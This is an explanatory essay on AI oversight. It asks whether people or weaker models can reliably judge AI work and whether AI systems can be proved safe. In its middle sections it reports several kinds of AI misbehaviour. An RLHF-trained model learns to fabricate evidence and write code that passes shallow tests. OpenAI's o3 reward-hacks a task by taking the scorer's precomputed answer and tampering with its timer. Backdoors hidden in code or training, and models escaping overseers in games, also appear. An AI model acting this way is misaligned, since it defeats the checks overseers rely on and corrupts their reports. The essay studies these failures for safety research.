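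The single-prover protocols also need a written procedure. For the lease, this could be "judge every clause, then every pair of clauses, and reject the lease if any fails". The verifier must know the procedure, despite being too slow to carry it out. *How to Avoid Debate* says that handling tasks people don't know how to do at all is an open problem. Nobody has a list of questions that would settle whether a new economic policy or drug program is wise, even with unlimited time to ask them. Debate is more flexible because the debaters can decide how to split up a claim, but this also lets a dishonest debater choose a split in which nobody can find the error.

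## How well do people and weaker models judge work that has no formal proof?

A family having a kitchen fitted judges the job by looking at the plans, talking to previous customers and opening a few drawers at the end. They have no certificate to check, and no list of questions that would settle whether the work is good. People accept most of the work they pay for after this kind of inspection, and much of what an AI system produces would have to be judged the same way. AI safety researchers have argued about how reliable such inspection is, and some have measured it, with people or weaker AI models as the judges.

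### Is good work easy to recognize?

Wentworth, whose halting-program example showed that checking can be harder than finding, thinks people are bad at judging even ordinary purchases. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he researched his keyboard, water bottle, carpet or fridge in depth, he would usually find a fault he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Such faults persist because buyers who can't see them don't reward companies for fixing them. He and Christiano had argued at length about single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow hot air out of the window and so draw warm outdoor air in through gaps in the room. The owner feels a cold breeze from the machine and has no reason to suspect that a two-hose model would cool the room better.

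Wentworth's explanation is that most of the skill in a field lies in knowing what to pay attention to. A customer who has never programmed can tell whether an app opens, but won't think to ask how hard its code will be to change. Another participant in these discussions gave the example of AES, a cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic even though nobody has yet proved it secure. That participant's rough guess was that researchers spent about ten times as much effort learning to recognize a good cipher as they then spent designing AES.

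Christiano disagrees, writing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of research and development. He has argued that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognize an important new idea she could never have had herself. It is far easier for physicists to confirm that general relativity explains the known observations than it would have been for them to invent the theory, and anyone who can run programs on a new graphics chip can tell whether it works.

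Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, also argues that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and companies judge their employees in a fraction of the time the employees spend working. He admits that shoppers do badly with nutritional supplements, because finding out what a pill contains takes laboratory equipment. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that evaluation is also easier for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

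His best evidence is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, by his estimate, and about 12 hours to review. The committees still agreed on 77 per cent of their decisions to accept or reject. Leike calls this an incredibly high rate, but much of it could be luck. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, which is close to the conference's usual rate, two committees choosing at random would agree

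0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5 per cent

of the time. The remaining 23 per cent of decisions, split evenly, mean that each committee accepted 11.5 per cent of the papers against the other's judgment. That is nearly half of everything it accepted. The reviewers did better with the strongest papers, where Leike reports 94 per cent agreement on acceptance. Even so, agreement shows only that reviewers share a standard, and two committees can share a mistake.

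Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could never convince anyone else, and every company would have to solve it again. One reply is that people who judge a colleague's proposal rely partly on the assumption that she was trying to get it right and that any mistakes are honest. Reviewers could not assume this about an AI system whose intentions they are trying to establish. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* adds that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. For example, an experiment that tests whether a monitor catches sabotage gives a number that another laboratory can reproduce, while an argument about how future systems will behave does not.

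The two sides disagree partly because they are making different claims. Christiano and Leike say that checking is easier than making, while Wentworth mostly argues that checking is not easy, and both can be true. A critic of Wentworth's post said he didn't care whether his fridge had hidden faults unless building a better fridge would be easier than noticing them. That is reasonable for a fridge, but someone deciding whether to run an AI system's code needs to know how often bad programs pass review. A review can take a hundredth of the effort of writing the program and still miss a serious flaw.

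Wentworth also says that choosing the best fridge for his own long-term values is not in NP, because he can't write down a test that the right fridge would pass. One commenter replied that the problem is worse than being outside NP, because nobody can describe any procedure, however slow, for finding that fridge. Counting all the permitted rotas for a large shop is probably outside NP too, but anyone can describe a slow way to do it. The protocols for human judgment had the same limit, since they need a written procedure to check against.

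### Plans that people could not have made

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that checking fails exactly where people would most want to use a superhuman system. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he considers a "pivotal act", meaning an action powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His argument runs as follows:

1. If people could carry out such an act with what they know today, they could do it without the AI.
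2. So the AI's plan must rely on facts about the world that people don't know.
3. People who lack those facts can't work out everything the plan would do.
4. So they can't establish that the plan is safe by inspecting it before they carry it out.

He adds that an AI whose plans people could fully understand beforehand would be much weaker than people in that field. By his analogy, someone in the thirteenth century who was shown a correct design for an air conditioner wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on laws of physics that nobody knew yet.

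The weakest part of the argument is what Yudkowsky concludes from the third step. People don't need to predict every effect of a plan to use it safely. The thirteenth-century reader could have the machine built and put a hand in front of it. Doctors have prescribed some medicines for decades without knowing how they work, because trials measured their effects. A plan could also include facts that people didn't know but can confirm, such as a chemical reaction that a laboratory can repeat. These checks work only if people can try the plan on a small scale first and any harm shows up early enough for them to stop. They wouldn't help with a plan that can only happen once, or with a machine that cools the room for ten years and then leaks poison.

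Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better alignment research or convincing demonstrations of the risk, none of which has to save the world alone. People would then judge a series of modest results and could learn from mistakes. He also calls Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". But most of his examples of easy checking involve an experiment, such as running a chip, testing software or waiting for other groups to replicate a result.

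Leike concedes that it is an open question how much easier evaluation is than doing the work when there is no feedback from the real world. For example, nobody can safely run a program that might break out of the computer testing it. A reviewer would have to find the hidden flaw by reading the code, and Leike suggests that rewriting the program from scratch could be easier. He gives the example of planting a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would find nothing wrong in the training code.

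Wentworth offered a counting argument for the same worry. Among all possible ten-page alignment proposals, those that look good to a reviewer vastly outnumber those that also are good. One participant illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2<sup>200</sup> proposals look promising and 2<sup>100</sup> of those are correct, a proposal drawn at random from the promising ones has a 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of being correct. Christiano replied that the argument would apply equally to proposals by human researchers, which are not almost all wrong. Like the argument from incompressible strings, Wentworth's argument counts every possibility equally, although neither people nor AI systems choose their proposals that way. It does show that a reviewer's approval isn't enough. The way the author produces proposals must also favor correct ones, and a system trained only to win approval may not do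 that.

### Doubts and blind spots

A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* distinguishes work that a reviewer knows is hard to check from work that looks fine to her because she has overlooked something. In the first case, she can send back a confusing program and ask for a simpler one, as Christiano did with the pile of sand. The commenter regards only the second case as really dangerous.

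Suppose a reviewer receives 100 flawed programs. She finds the flaw in 60 and returns another 35 because she can't follow them. The other five look correct, so she approves them. If she becomes more cautious about confusing code, she will reject more good programs but still approve those five, because they never confused her. In proof-system terms, her doubts make her review less complete because they lead her to reject good programs, and her blind spots make it less sound because they lead her to approve flawed ones. The single-hose air conditioner is a blind spot for most buyers, and the training code with the rigged random numbers is another example of a flaw that raises no doubts.

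The commenter expects blind spots to be rare with a good reviewer. This is plausible for ordinary colleagues' work, but an author who knows what the reviewer tends to miss could confine every flaw to those blind spots. MIRI's list makes the same point about the people who rate an AI system's answers during training. Their errors are regular and predictable, so a system that learns to maximize their ratings will learn to produce whatever they wrongly rate highly.

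A reviewer with a blind spot needs somebody to point out the flaw. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* reports that a language model trained to criticize answers helped people find 50 per cent more flaws than they found unaided, although the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. Leike's team also compared the flaws a model could recognize with those it mentioned when asked for criticism. Leike was encouraged that the gap was surprisingly small, but worried that it did not shrink as the models grew larger.

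### Judging a story from two people who have read it

Debate is a more systematic way of getting someone to point at the flaw, and researchers have tested it mostly on reading comprehension tasks. The judge answers a question about a long story without reading it, relying on advisers who have the text. This imitates the position of a person dealing with an AI system that knows far more than they do.

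In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as both advisers and judges. Two advisers argued for opposite answers to a question about a story and could show the judge short quotations from it. In the baseline, the judge could question a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent of the time with one adviser.

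Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the advisers with language models.

| Judges and baseline | Correct at baseline | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with a single human adviser (Michael and colleagues) | 74 per cent | 84 per cent |
| People, compared with no help (Khan and colleagues) | 60 per cent | 88 per cent |
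| Weaker language models, compared with no help (Khan and colleagues) | 48 per cent | 76 per cent |

The gains in the table don't show that one team's debates worked better than the other's, because the baselines differ and a judge who gets no help is easy to improve on. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the researchers selected arguments for their persuasiveness. This is encouraging because it suggests that skill in argument helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

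The quotations probably explain part of the success. The software compared each one with the text and showed the judge which were real, so neither side could pass off an invented quotation as real. Each verified quotation worked as a small certificate. An AI system arguing about the effects of a new law would have few such quotations.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. On every task, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser when the researchers assigned the adviser's side at random. Debate also helped on the reading task compared with judges answering alone, since only the debaters had the text, but the results of that comparison were mixed on the other tasks. Stronger debaters made the judges more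 accurate, but by less than in the earlier work.

These tests used older models, and questions about a story have right answers that its readers can look up. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate between two AI advisers improved accuracy by 10 per cent overall compared with a single AI adviser. The gain was 15.2 per cent for judges with mainstream views on the subject but only 4.7 per cent for skeptics. Debate seems to help most when the judge is already inclined towards the truth, so it may be least useful to the judges who most need help.

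In a second experiment, the researchers used language models as judges. Models given personas with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges and 69.8 per cent for models without personas. A company could therefore use models to judge questions like these without losing accuracy, but even the models with personas were wrong more than a fifth of the time.

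### Training an author to suit its judge

The judges in the debate experiments mostly faced models that had not been trained to win their approval. AI companies do train their models on human ratings, which changes the answers a judge sees. Usually, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

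In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to check a model's answers. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Some answers came from a model before RLHF and others from the same model afterwards. The training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

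Without being asked to deceive anyone, the model learned to choose evidence selectively or make it up, and to write programs that passed the simple tests a person would try but failed on other inputs. These are blind spots in the sense above, because the checkers became more confident in wrong answers. The checkers had little time, and longer checks would presumably have exposed some of the errors. Christiano has argued that fooling people is easier than doing good work when they check briefly, but harder when they check for longer with help from well-informed critics. No experiment has yet tested this with a superhuman system.

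Training can also make work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems and a verifier that was much smaller than the model it judged. The training alternated between two tasks:

1. The small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model learned to play two parts. In the helpful part, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In the sneaky part, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

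Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier to follow. People working under time pressure also judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though only the small model had served as the verifier in training. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions, which the training had made more convincing.

The researchers compared this with training the model only to get the right answer. That produced the highest scores, but people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when they judged the resulting solutions. Part of the difficulty of checking a model's work may therefore come from how developers train the model.

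In the prover-verifier game, the researchers knew the correct answer to every problem, so they could reward the helpful model for being right as well as convincing. In the other experiment, the reward came from human ratings, which depended only on whether an answer looked right. When nobody knows the answer to a question, a developer can reward a model only for looking right, though the skill of writing clear and honest solutions may carry over from questions that people can mark.

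### What happens as the gap grows

All these experiments involve a judge who is somewhat weaker than the author. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates what happens when the gap is larger by treating oversight as a contest between an overseer and a model trying to escape oversight. It uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games for every loss. For each of four games, the paper measures how a model's skill in either role depends on its general ability. Skill rises with ability over a middle range and is roughly flat below and above it.

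They then calculated how well people could do with a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next if it passes. With a total gap of 400 points and the best choice of steps, the estimated chances of success were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 per cent |
| Mafia, a party game with a hidden traitor | 13.5 per cent |
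| Finding a backdoor planted in code | 10.0 per cent |
| A simulated military conflict | 9.4 per cent |

The chances fall further as the supervised systems become stronger. These figures come from curves fitted to games between existing models, and a different game or a better method of checking could change them a lot. The backdoor result is still a problem for the view that people can review code more easily than write it, because the author in this game is trying to hide something.

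The error rate in these four games depends on who is better at the game, whereas in complexity theory a more powerful prover gains nothing against a sum-check verifier. An informal check that works against today's systems may therefore stop working against later ones, and we could not predict when from its current results.

Adding more model judges may help less than it appears to. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models used as judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If several judges share a blind spot, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

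Language models that grade answers can make mistakes that a human grader wouldn't. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that compare a student model's answer with the correct one. They often marked an answer as correct when it consisted only of a colon or a phrase announcing that the solution would follow. Once researchers have found such a trick, they can train the judge to resist it, but a system in training tries vast numbers of answers and could find other tricks first.

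### Can the judge be talked round?

Yampolskiy objects that human judges can be manipulated, especially by a system that knows a lot about people. He had no measurements to support this in 2019, but there are now several.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. The charity result is stronger evidence, because people may tell a researcher they have changed their minds just to be polite, while a donation costs them money.

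A persuasive AI system can be honest, as an excellent teacher is. Two experiments from 2025 tested whether AI systems can also persuade people of things that are false. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had people take a quiz while either a language model or a person who earned a bonus for success tried to influence their answers. The model was better than the human persuaders at steering people towards both correct and wrong answers. In a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg's group tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Special training raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

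This supports Yampolskiy's objection when a judge hears from one AI system and then decides. It also fits the debate experiments, where judges made worse decisions with a single adviser than with two opponents. But his objection doesn't cover every judge. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, persuasive debaters made judges more accurate because each side had an opponent with access to the same text. The quiz takers and donors heard only one side and had little chance to look anything up.

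The way people check work also limits how much persuasion can sway them. Reviewers could read an AI system's code without seeing its explanation of the code, or ask for answers in a form that leaves little room for rhetoric, such as a number or the location of a clause. The kernel of a proof checker resists persuasion most, because no argument can change the rules it applies. None of these measures helps with a question like whether an economic policy is wise, where reviewers have little to judge except the arguments.

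### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic tests are an alternative to human judges, who may be easy to persuade. Programmers routinely test new code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a collection of 500 real programming problems with such tests. Human reviewers approved every problem before the release, and AI companies long used the collection to compare their models.

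In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. In at least 82 of these (59.4 per cent), the tests rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test depends on a detail missing from the instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that converts dates but the test looks for one named "convert_date", a correct function named "date_converter" will fail. At least 16.4 per cent of the whole collection is therefore faulty.

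OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original programmer's solution will use the expected name and pass, while one that works out its own correct answer may fail, so such a test measures memory more than skill. The experts who had approved the problems had time to think, and nobody was trying to deceive them, but they were checking whether the tests looked fair. The faults became obvious only after models had produced many correct solutions that failed.

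Work can also pass tests without being good enough. For *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had an AI agent attempt 18 tasks from large software projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests on about 38 per cent of the tasks, but when METR's staff read the code, they found none of it ready for use. It lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was badly written in other ways. These are the faults Wentworth has in mind, which matter to the next programmer but don't show when the program runs.

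A capable system can also tamper with the test itself. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to write a faster version of a program. Instead, o3 searched the scoring software's memory for the answer the software had already calculated, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timer. It got an excellent score without writing the faster program. A test doesn't reliably measure a model's ability if the model can find the correct answer in the scoring software.

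METR could recognize this as cheating because its staff read the record of what the model had done. Deciding how to count such runs is now a large part of measuring a model's ability. METR summarizes that ability as a *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

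An example with invented numbers shows how the range can be so wide. Suppose the longest tasks in a collection take a person 16 hours. A model honestly completes 90 per cent of the one-hour tasks, 70 per cent of the four-hour tasks and 30 per cent of the 16-hour tasks, and it passes another 40 per cent of the 16-hour tasks by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate falls below 50 per cent somewhere between four and 16 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is still 70 per cent at 16 hours, so the horizon lies beyond the longest task and the researchers have to extrapolate. METR had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it did not consider the June figures robust.

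Neither way of scoring a run in which the model cheats is plainly correct. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The researchers must also decide what counts as cheating when the instructions didn't forbid a shortcut. Reading a file that happens to contain the answer might be dishonest in an exam but good practice in an office, and the automatic scorer gives both the same mark.

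## Can an AI system itself be proved safe, and not just its answers?

Tests and reviews cover work that an AI system has already done. A mathematical proof would be the strongest assurance that the system won't cause serious harm later, in situations nobody has tried. Some researchers argue that the theory of computation rules out such proofs, while others want to require them before anyone can run advanced AI.

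### A judge for every program

No program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. *Rice's theorem*, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property of what a program computes, such as "outputs 7 for some input", as long as some programs have the property and others don't. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as being more than 100 lines long, which is easy to check.

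Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, made a similar argument about harm, which they published in a journal in 2021. They grant, for the sake of argument, that people could write perfect safety rules in a programming language. Suppose that a program called Harm could then report, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people. Given any program T and input I, somebody could write a new program with two steps:

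1. Run T on the input I.
2. If T stops, carry out an action that harms people.

T only calculates, so the first step harms nobody. The new program therefore harms people exactly when T halts, which means Harm could be used to decide whether any program halts. Since no program can do that, Harm can't exist.

Even a very short program can be hard to judge. A program of a dozen lines could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, check whether each is the sum of two primes, and wipe the computer's disk if it finds one that isn't. The disk is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is still unproved, is true. A method that could always tell whether a program is harmful would therefore also settle the conjecture.

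Alfonseca and his co-authors conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, and Brcic and Yampolskiy list this among the proven limits on AI. But Yampolskiy notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". The proof doesn't show that any particular AI system is impossible to judge.

The conclusion also depends on a demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that blocked every harmful action and a few harmless ones would not meet this definition, although most people would be happy with it.

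One of the paper's own examples shows how much people can prove about particular programs. A "busy beaver" is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before it stops. In 2016, the best program known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024, an online collaboration completed the missing proofs and checked them in Coq, establishing that no five-state program runs for longer and then stops. People have now settled whether each five-state program halts when it starts on a blank tape, even though no general method can decide this for all programs.

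Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that, under their definitions, an AI system can't be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The halting argument gives an idea of why. Suppose a program queries the system about whether the program will halt, then does the opposite of what the system answers, but halts if the system declines to answer. Either answer would be false, so a safe system has to decline, and the program halts. A person who trusts the system can work this out and give the correct answer, which the system can't, so the system isn't an AGI.

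The result depends heavily on the word "always". The system fails on a question designed to defeat it, and a similar program that consulted a person would defeat that person too. Such a failure gives little reason to expect the system to make a false claim about a bridge or a medicine.

### Programs that come with a proof

People usually reply to these theorems as they did to Wentworth's halting example. Nobody has to judge every program, because the verifier can demand a proof and refuse to run any program without one.

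Alfonseca and his co-authors accepted that methods for restricted kinds of programs help in fields such as train scheduling, but rejected them for a superintelligence because it would use a language that can express any program and take the state of the world as its input. People can write provably safe programs in such a language too, so the language is no obstacle. An input as complicated as the world is a more serious difficulty.

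A verifier that demands a proof of safety will also reject some harmless programs. Simulating a harmful program of the kind in the theorem for long enough will reveal that it is harmful. If every harmless program had a proof that it was harmless, one could always tell whether a program was harmful by simulating it and searching for a proof at the same time, because one of the two would eventually succeed. No procedure can do this for every program, so some harmless programs have no proof.

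In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee turned this approach into a practical method called *proof-carrying code*. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used it for small programs that strangers want to add to the core of an operating system. It works as follows:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy.
2. The programmer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
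3. The owner's software goes through the program and lists the conditions that must hold for it to be safe.
4. A proof checker confirms that the proof establishes every condition.
5. The program runs at full speed, with no further checks.

Suppose a phone accepts a program that adds up a list of n numbers. The numbers occupy places 0 to n − 1 in the phone's memory, and the next place holds a password. The policy is that the program may read only from the list. The program sets i and the total to 0. As long as i < n, it adds the number in place i to the total and increases i by 1. The programmer also supplies a hint, "i is never negative", and the phone's software works out three conditions:

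- 0 is not negative.
- If i is not negative and i < n, then place i is in the list.
- If i is not negative, then i + 1 is not negative.

Each condition has a one-line proof, so the phone runs the program. If a thief changes "i < n" to "i ≤ n", the second condition becomes false, because place n holds the password. The thief can't reuse the old proof, because the phone works out the conditions from the program it received.

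The phone's check doesn't depend on who wrote the program, so a superhuman AI could have written it. But the proof shows only that the program follows the policy. A program that always gave a total of 0 would pass, because it never reads the password. According to IMDEA Software, a research institute in Madrid, neither the proof checker nor the software that lists the conditions depends on the policy. The phone's owner can therefore add a rule about correct totals without replacing either one.

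Producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty in the 1990s. AI systems that can write millions of lines of Lean may remove much of that difficulty.

### A model of the world, a specification and a verifier

A phone's memory has exact rules, but most harm happens outside the computer. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, which proposes extending such proofs to physical machines such as drones and DNA synthesizers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general framework with three components:

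- A *world model* describes how the AI system and its surroundings could affect each other.
- A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A *verifier* supplies a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model allows. The guarantee can be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI system controls the water in a fish tank that overflows at 100 liters. Every minute it reads a sensor and chooses how many liters to add. The world model states that the sensor is wrong by at most 1 liter and that the drain removes between 2 and 5 liters a minute. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 liters. If the sensor reads r and the system adds f liters, the tank will hold at most

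r + 1 + f − 2 = r + f − 1

liters a minute later. The verifier can therefore allow any f up to 101 − r.

Now suppose a leaf blocks the drain. The sensor reads 95 liters, but the tank holds 96, and the verifier lets the system add 6. That brings the total to 102 liters, so the tank overflows. The proof contained no mistake, but it relied on a model in which the drain could not be blocked.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that, where feasible, a world model should allow for more than is likely to happen. If the model allows for the drain removing nothing, the limit on f becomes 99 − r, or zero when r is above 99, and a blocked drain can no longer cause a flood. However, the system can't keep the tank quite as full. The model doesn't have to describe everything, and can leave out the color of the fish. But somebody has to decide what to leave out, and this model also leaves out water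 from other sources, such as a child with a garden hose, which could still cause a flood.

### Does the model match the world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that nobody will soon have strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs would not make the landing software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or what would happen if a transistor in the computer broke. According to figures that Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent. Dickson still supports using such tools for code.

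He considers biology much harder. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's starting state. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of storage. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

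According to a reply posted with Dickson's essay, the proponents want to prove something narrower. Their examples include DNA synthesizers that can't make certain known pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. A synthesizer could compare every stretch of 50 letters in an order with a list of forbidden stretches. An order of 30,000 letters contains 29,951 stretches of that length, and a program can check them all without simulating a human body, which answers Dickson's point about simulation. But the list doesn't cover new pathogens, which people would fear most from a superhuman designer.

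Omohundro also replied that physicists already have exact laws for everything in ordinary human experience. Other participants doubted that this helps, because nobody can calculate much about a cell from the laws of particle physics. Engineers normally combine theory with measurements, and they build bridges stronger than their calculations require to leave a margin for error. The cautious version of the fish-tank model also leaves a margin. This works for a tank because the worst that a drain can do is obvious. But nobody knows how to set a reassuringly low limit on the harm that could come from a conversation between an AI system and a politician.

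Even with a perfect model, somebody has to confirm that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson points out that a DNA synthesizer could have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor, and that a customer can't see which chatbot is answering over the internet. Succinct arguments can confirm which program produced the chatbot's answer, but they take a lot of computation. The synthesizer would still need physical inspections.

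*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn their world models from experience, in a form that people can analyze mathematically. It cites earlier research showing that one can measure how far such a model is from reality. If a learned model puts the chance of a flood at 0.1 per cent a year, and is wrong by at most 0.2 percentage points, the real chance is at most 0.3 per cent. But the measurement covers only conditions like those in which it was made, so data from a tank whose drain had never blocked would not reveal the risk of a blocked drain.

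### Who writes the specification?

An empty tank never overflows, so a system could satisfy the specification and still let all the fish die. The owner could add a minimum of 40 liters, a temperature range, and a limit on chlorine. Each condition rules out one way to kill the fish, but the guarantee doesn't cover anything the owner forgot to specify.

For many dangers, nobody knows how to write even a first version of a specification. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A rule against false statements would miss a genuine photograph that misleads people because it is presented out of context. The effect of an answer also depends on what the user does with it, such as putting it in a speech or posting it online.

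A participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay distinguished between proving that a program behaves as intended, whatever input an attacker sends it, and proving that it will never damage anything else. The participant thought the first was within reach of today's methods, because it concerns only the program. The second would require a description of every system the program might affect, including undiscovered faults, because a series of ordinary requests could, for example, set off an unknown bug in somebody's database.

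Omohundro answered that he mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI systems. People would prove that their software has no security holes and that their hardware doesn't leak secret keys. An untrusted AI could supply designs with proofs for a trusted program to check. This avoids having to define good behavior for an AI system. Another participant objected that a hostile system could build its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. He added that his final arrangement requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, which would take political agreement as well as mathematics.

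Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. He also argues that developers who produced only such software, instead of generally capable AI, could not compete.

In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and he thought this would lead to many more safety proofs. The machine-checked proofs of late 2026 suggest that those experts were, if anything, too cautious. Dickson had also expected AI to become good at proving theorems, but he thought that building the model and writing the specification would be harder. A better theorem prover doesn't reveal hazards that the model leaves out, such as a leaf that might block the drain.

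Dickson went further, arguing that even AI as capable as human experts would probably not help enough, since experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems. This argument is less convincing, because such systems could do a thousand times as much work as people have done so far. They would still have to wait for experiments, and people would have to check the models they produced.

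### Proofs about neural networks

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, so a proof about such a system has to account for the network's weights. Researchers have mostly studied networks built from *ReLU* units, which calculate a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative.

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, and two units:

a = ReLU(2x − 1) and b = ReLU(1 − 2x).

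Its output is a + b, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1. A quick method bounds each unit separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so this method proves only that the output is at most 2. An exact method also tracks which units are zero. If x is above 1/2, b is zero and the output is 2x − 1. Otherwise a is zero and the output is 1 − 2x. Both are at most 1, so the claim is true.

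With 300 units, there could be up to 2<sup>300</sup> (about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>) combinations of zero and nonzero units. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can break a simple rule like this one is *NP-complete*, meaning that the problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. One input that breaks the rule is a short certificate, but a network that obeys the rule may have no short proof of it. This is a worst-case result, and software can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. The same researchers built a program that proved several rules about 300-unit networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

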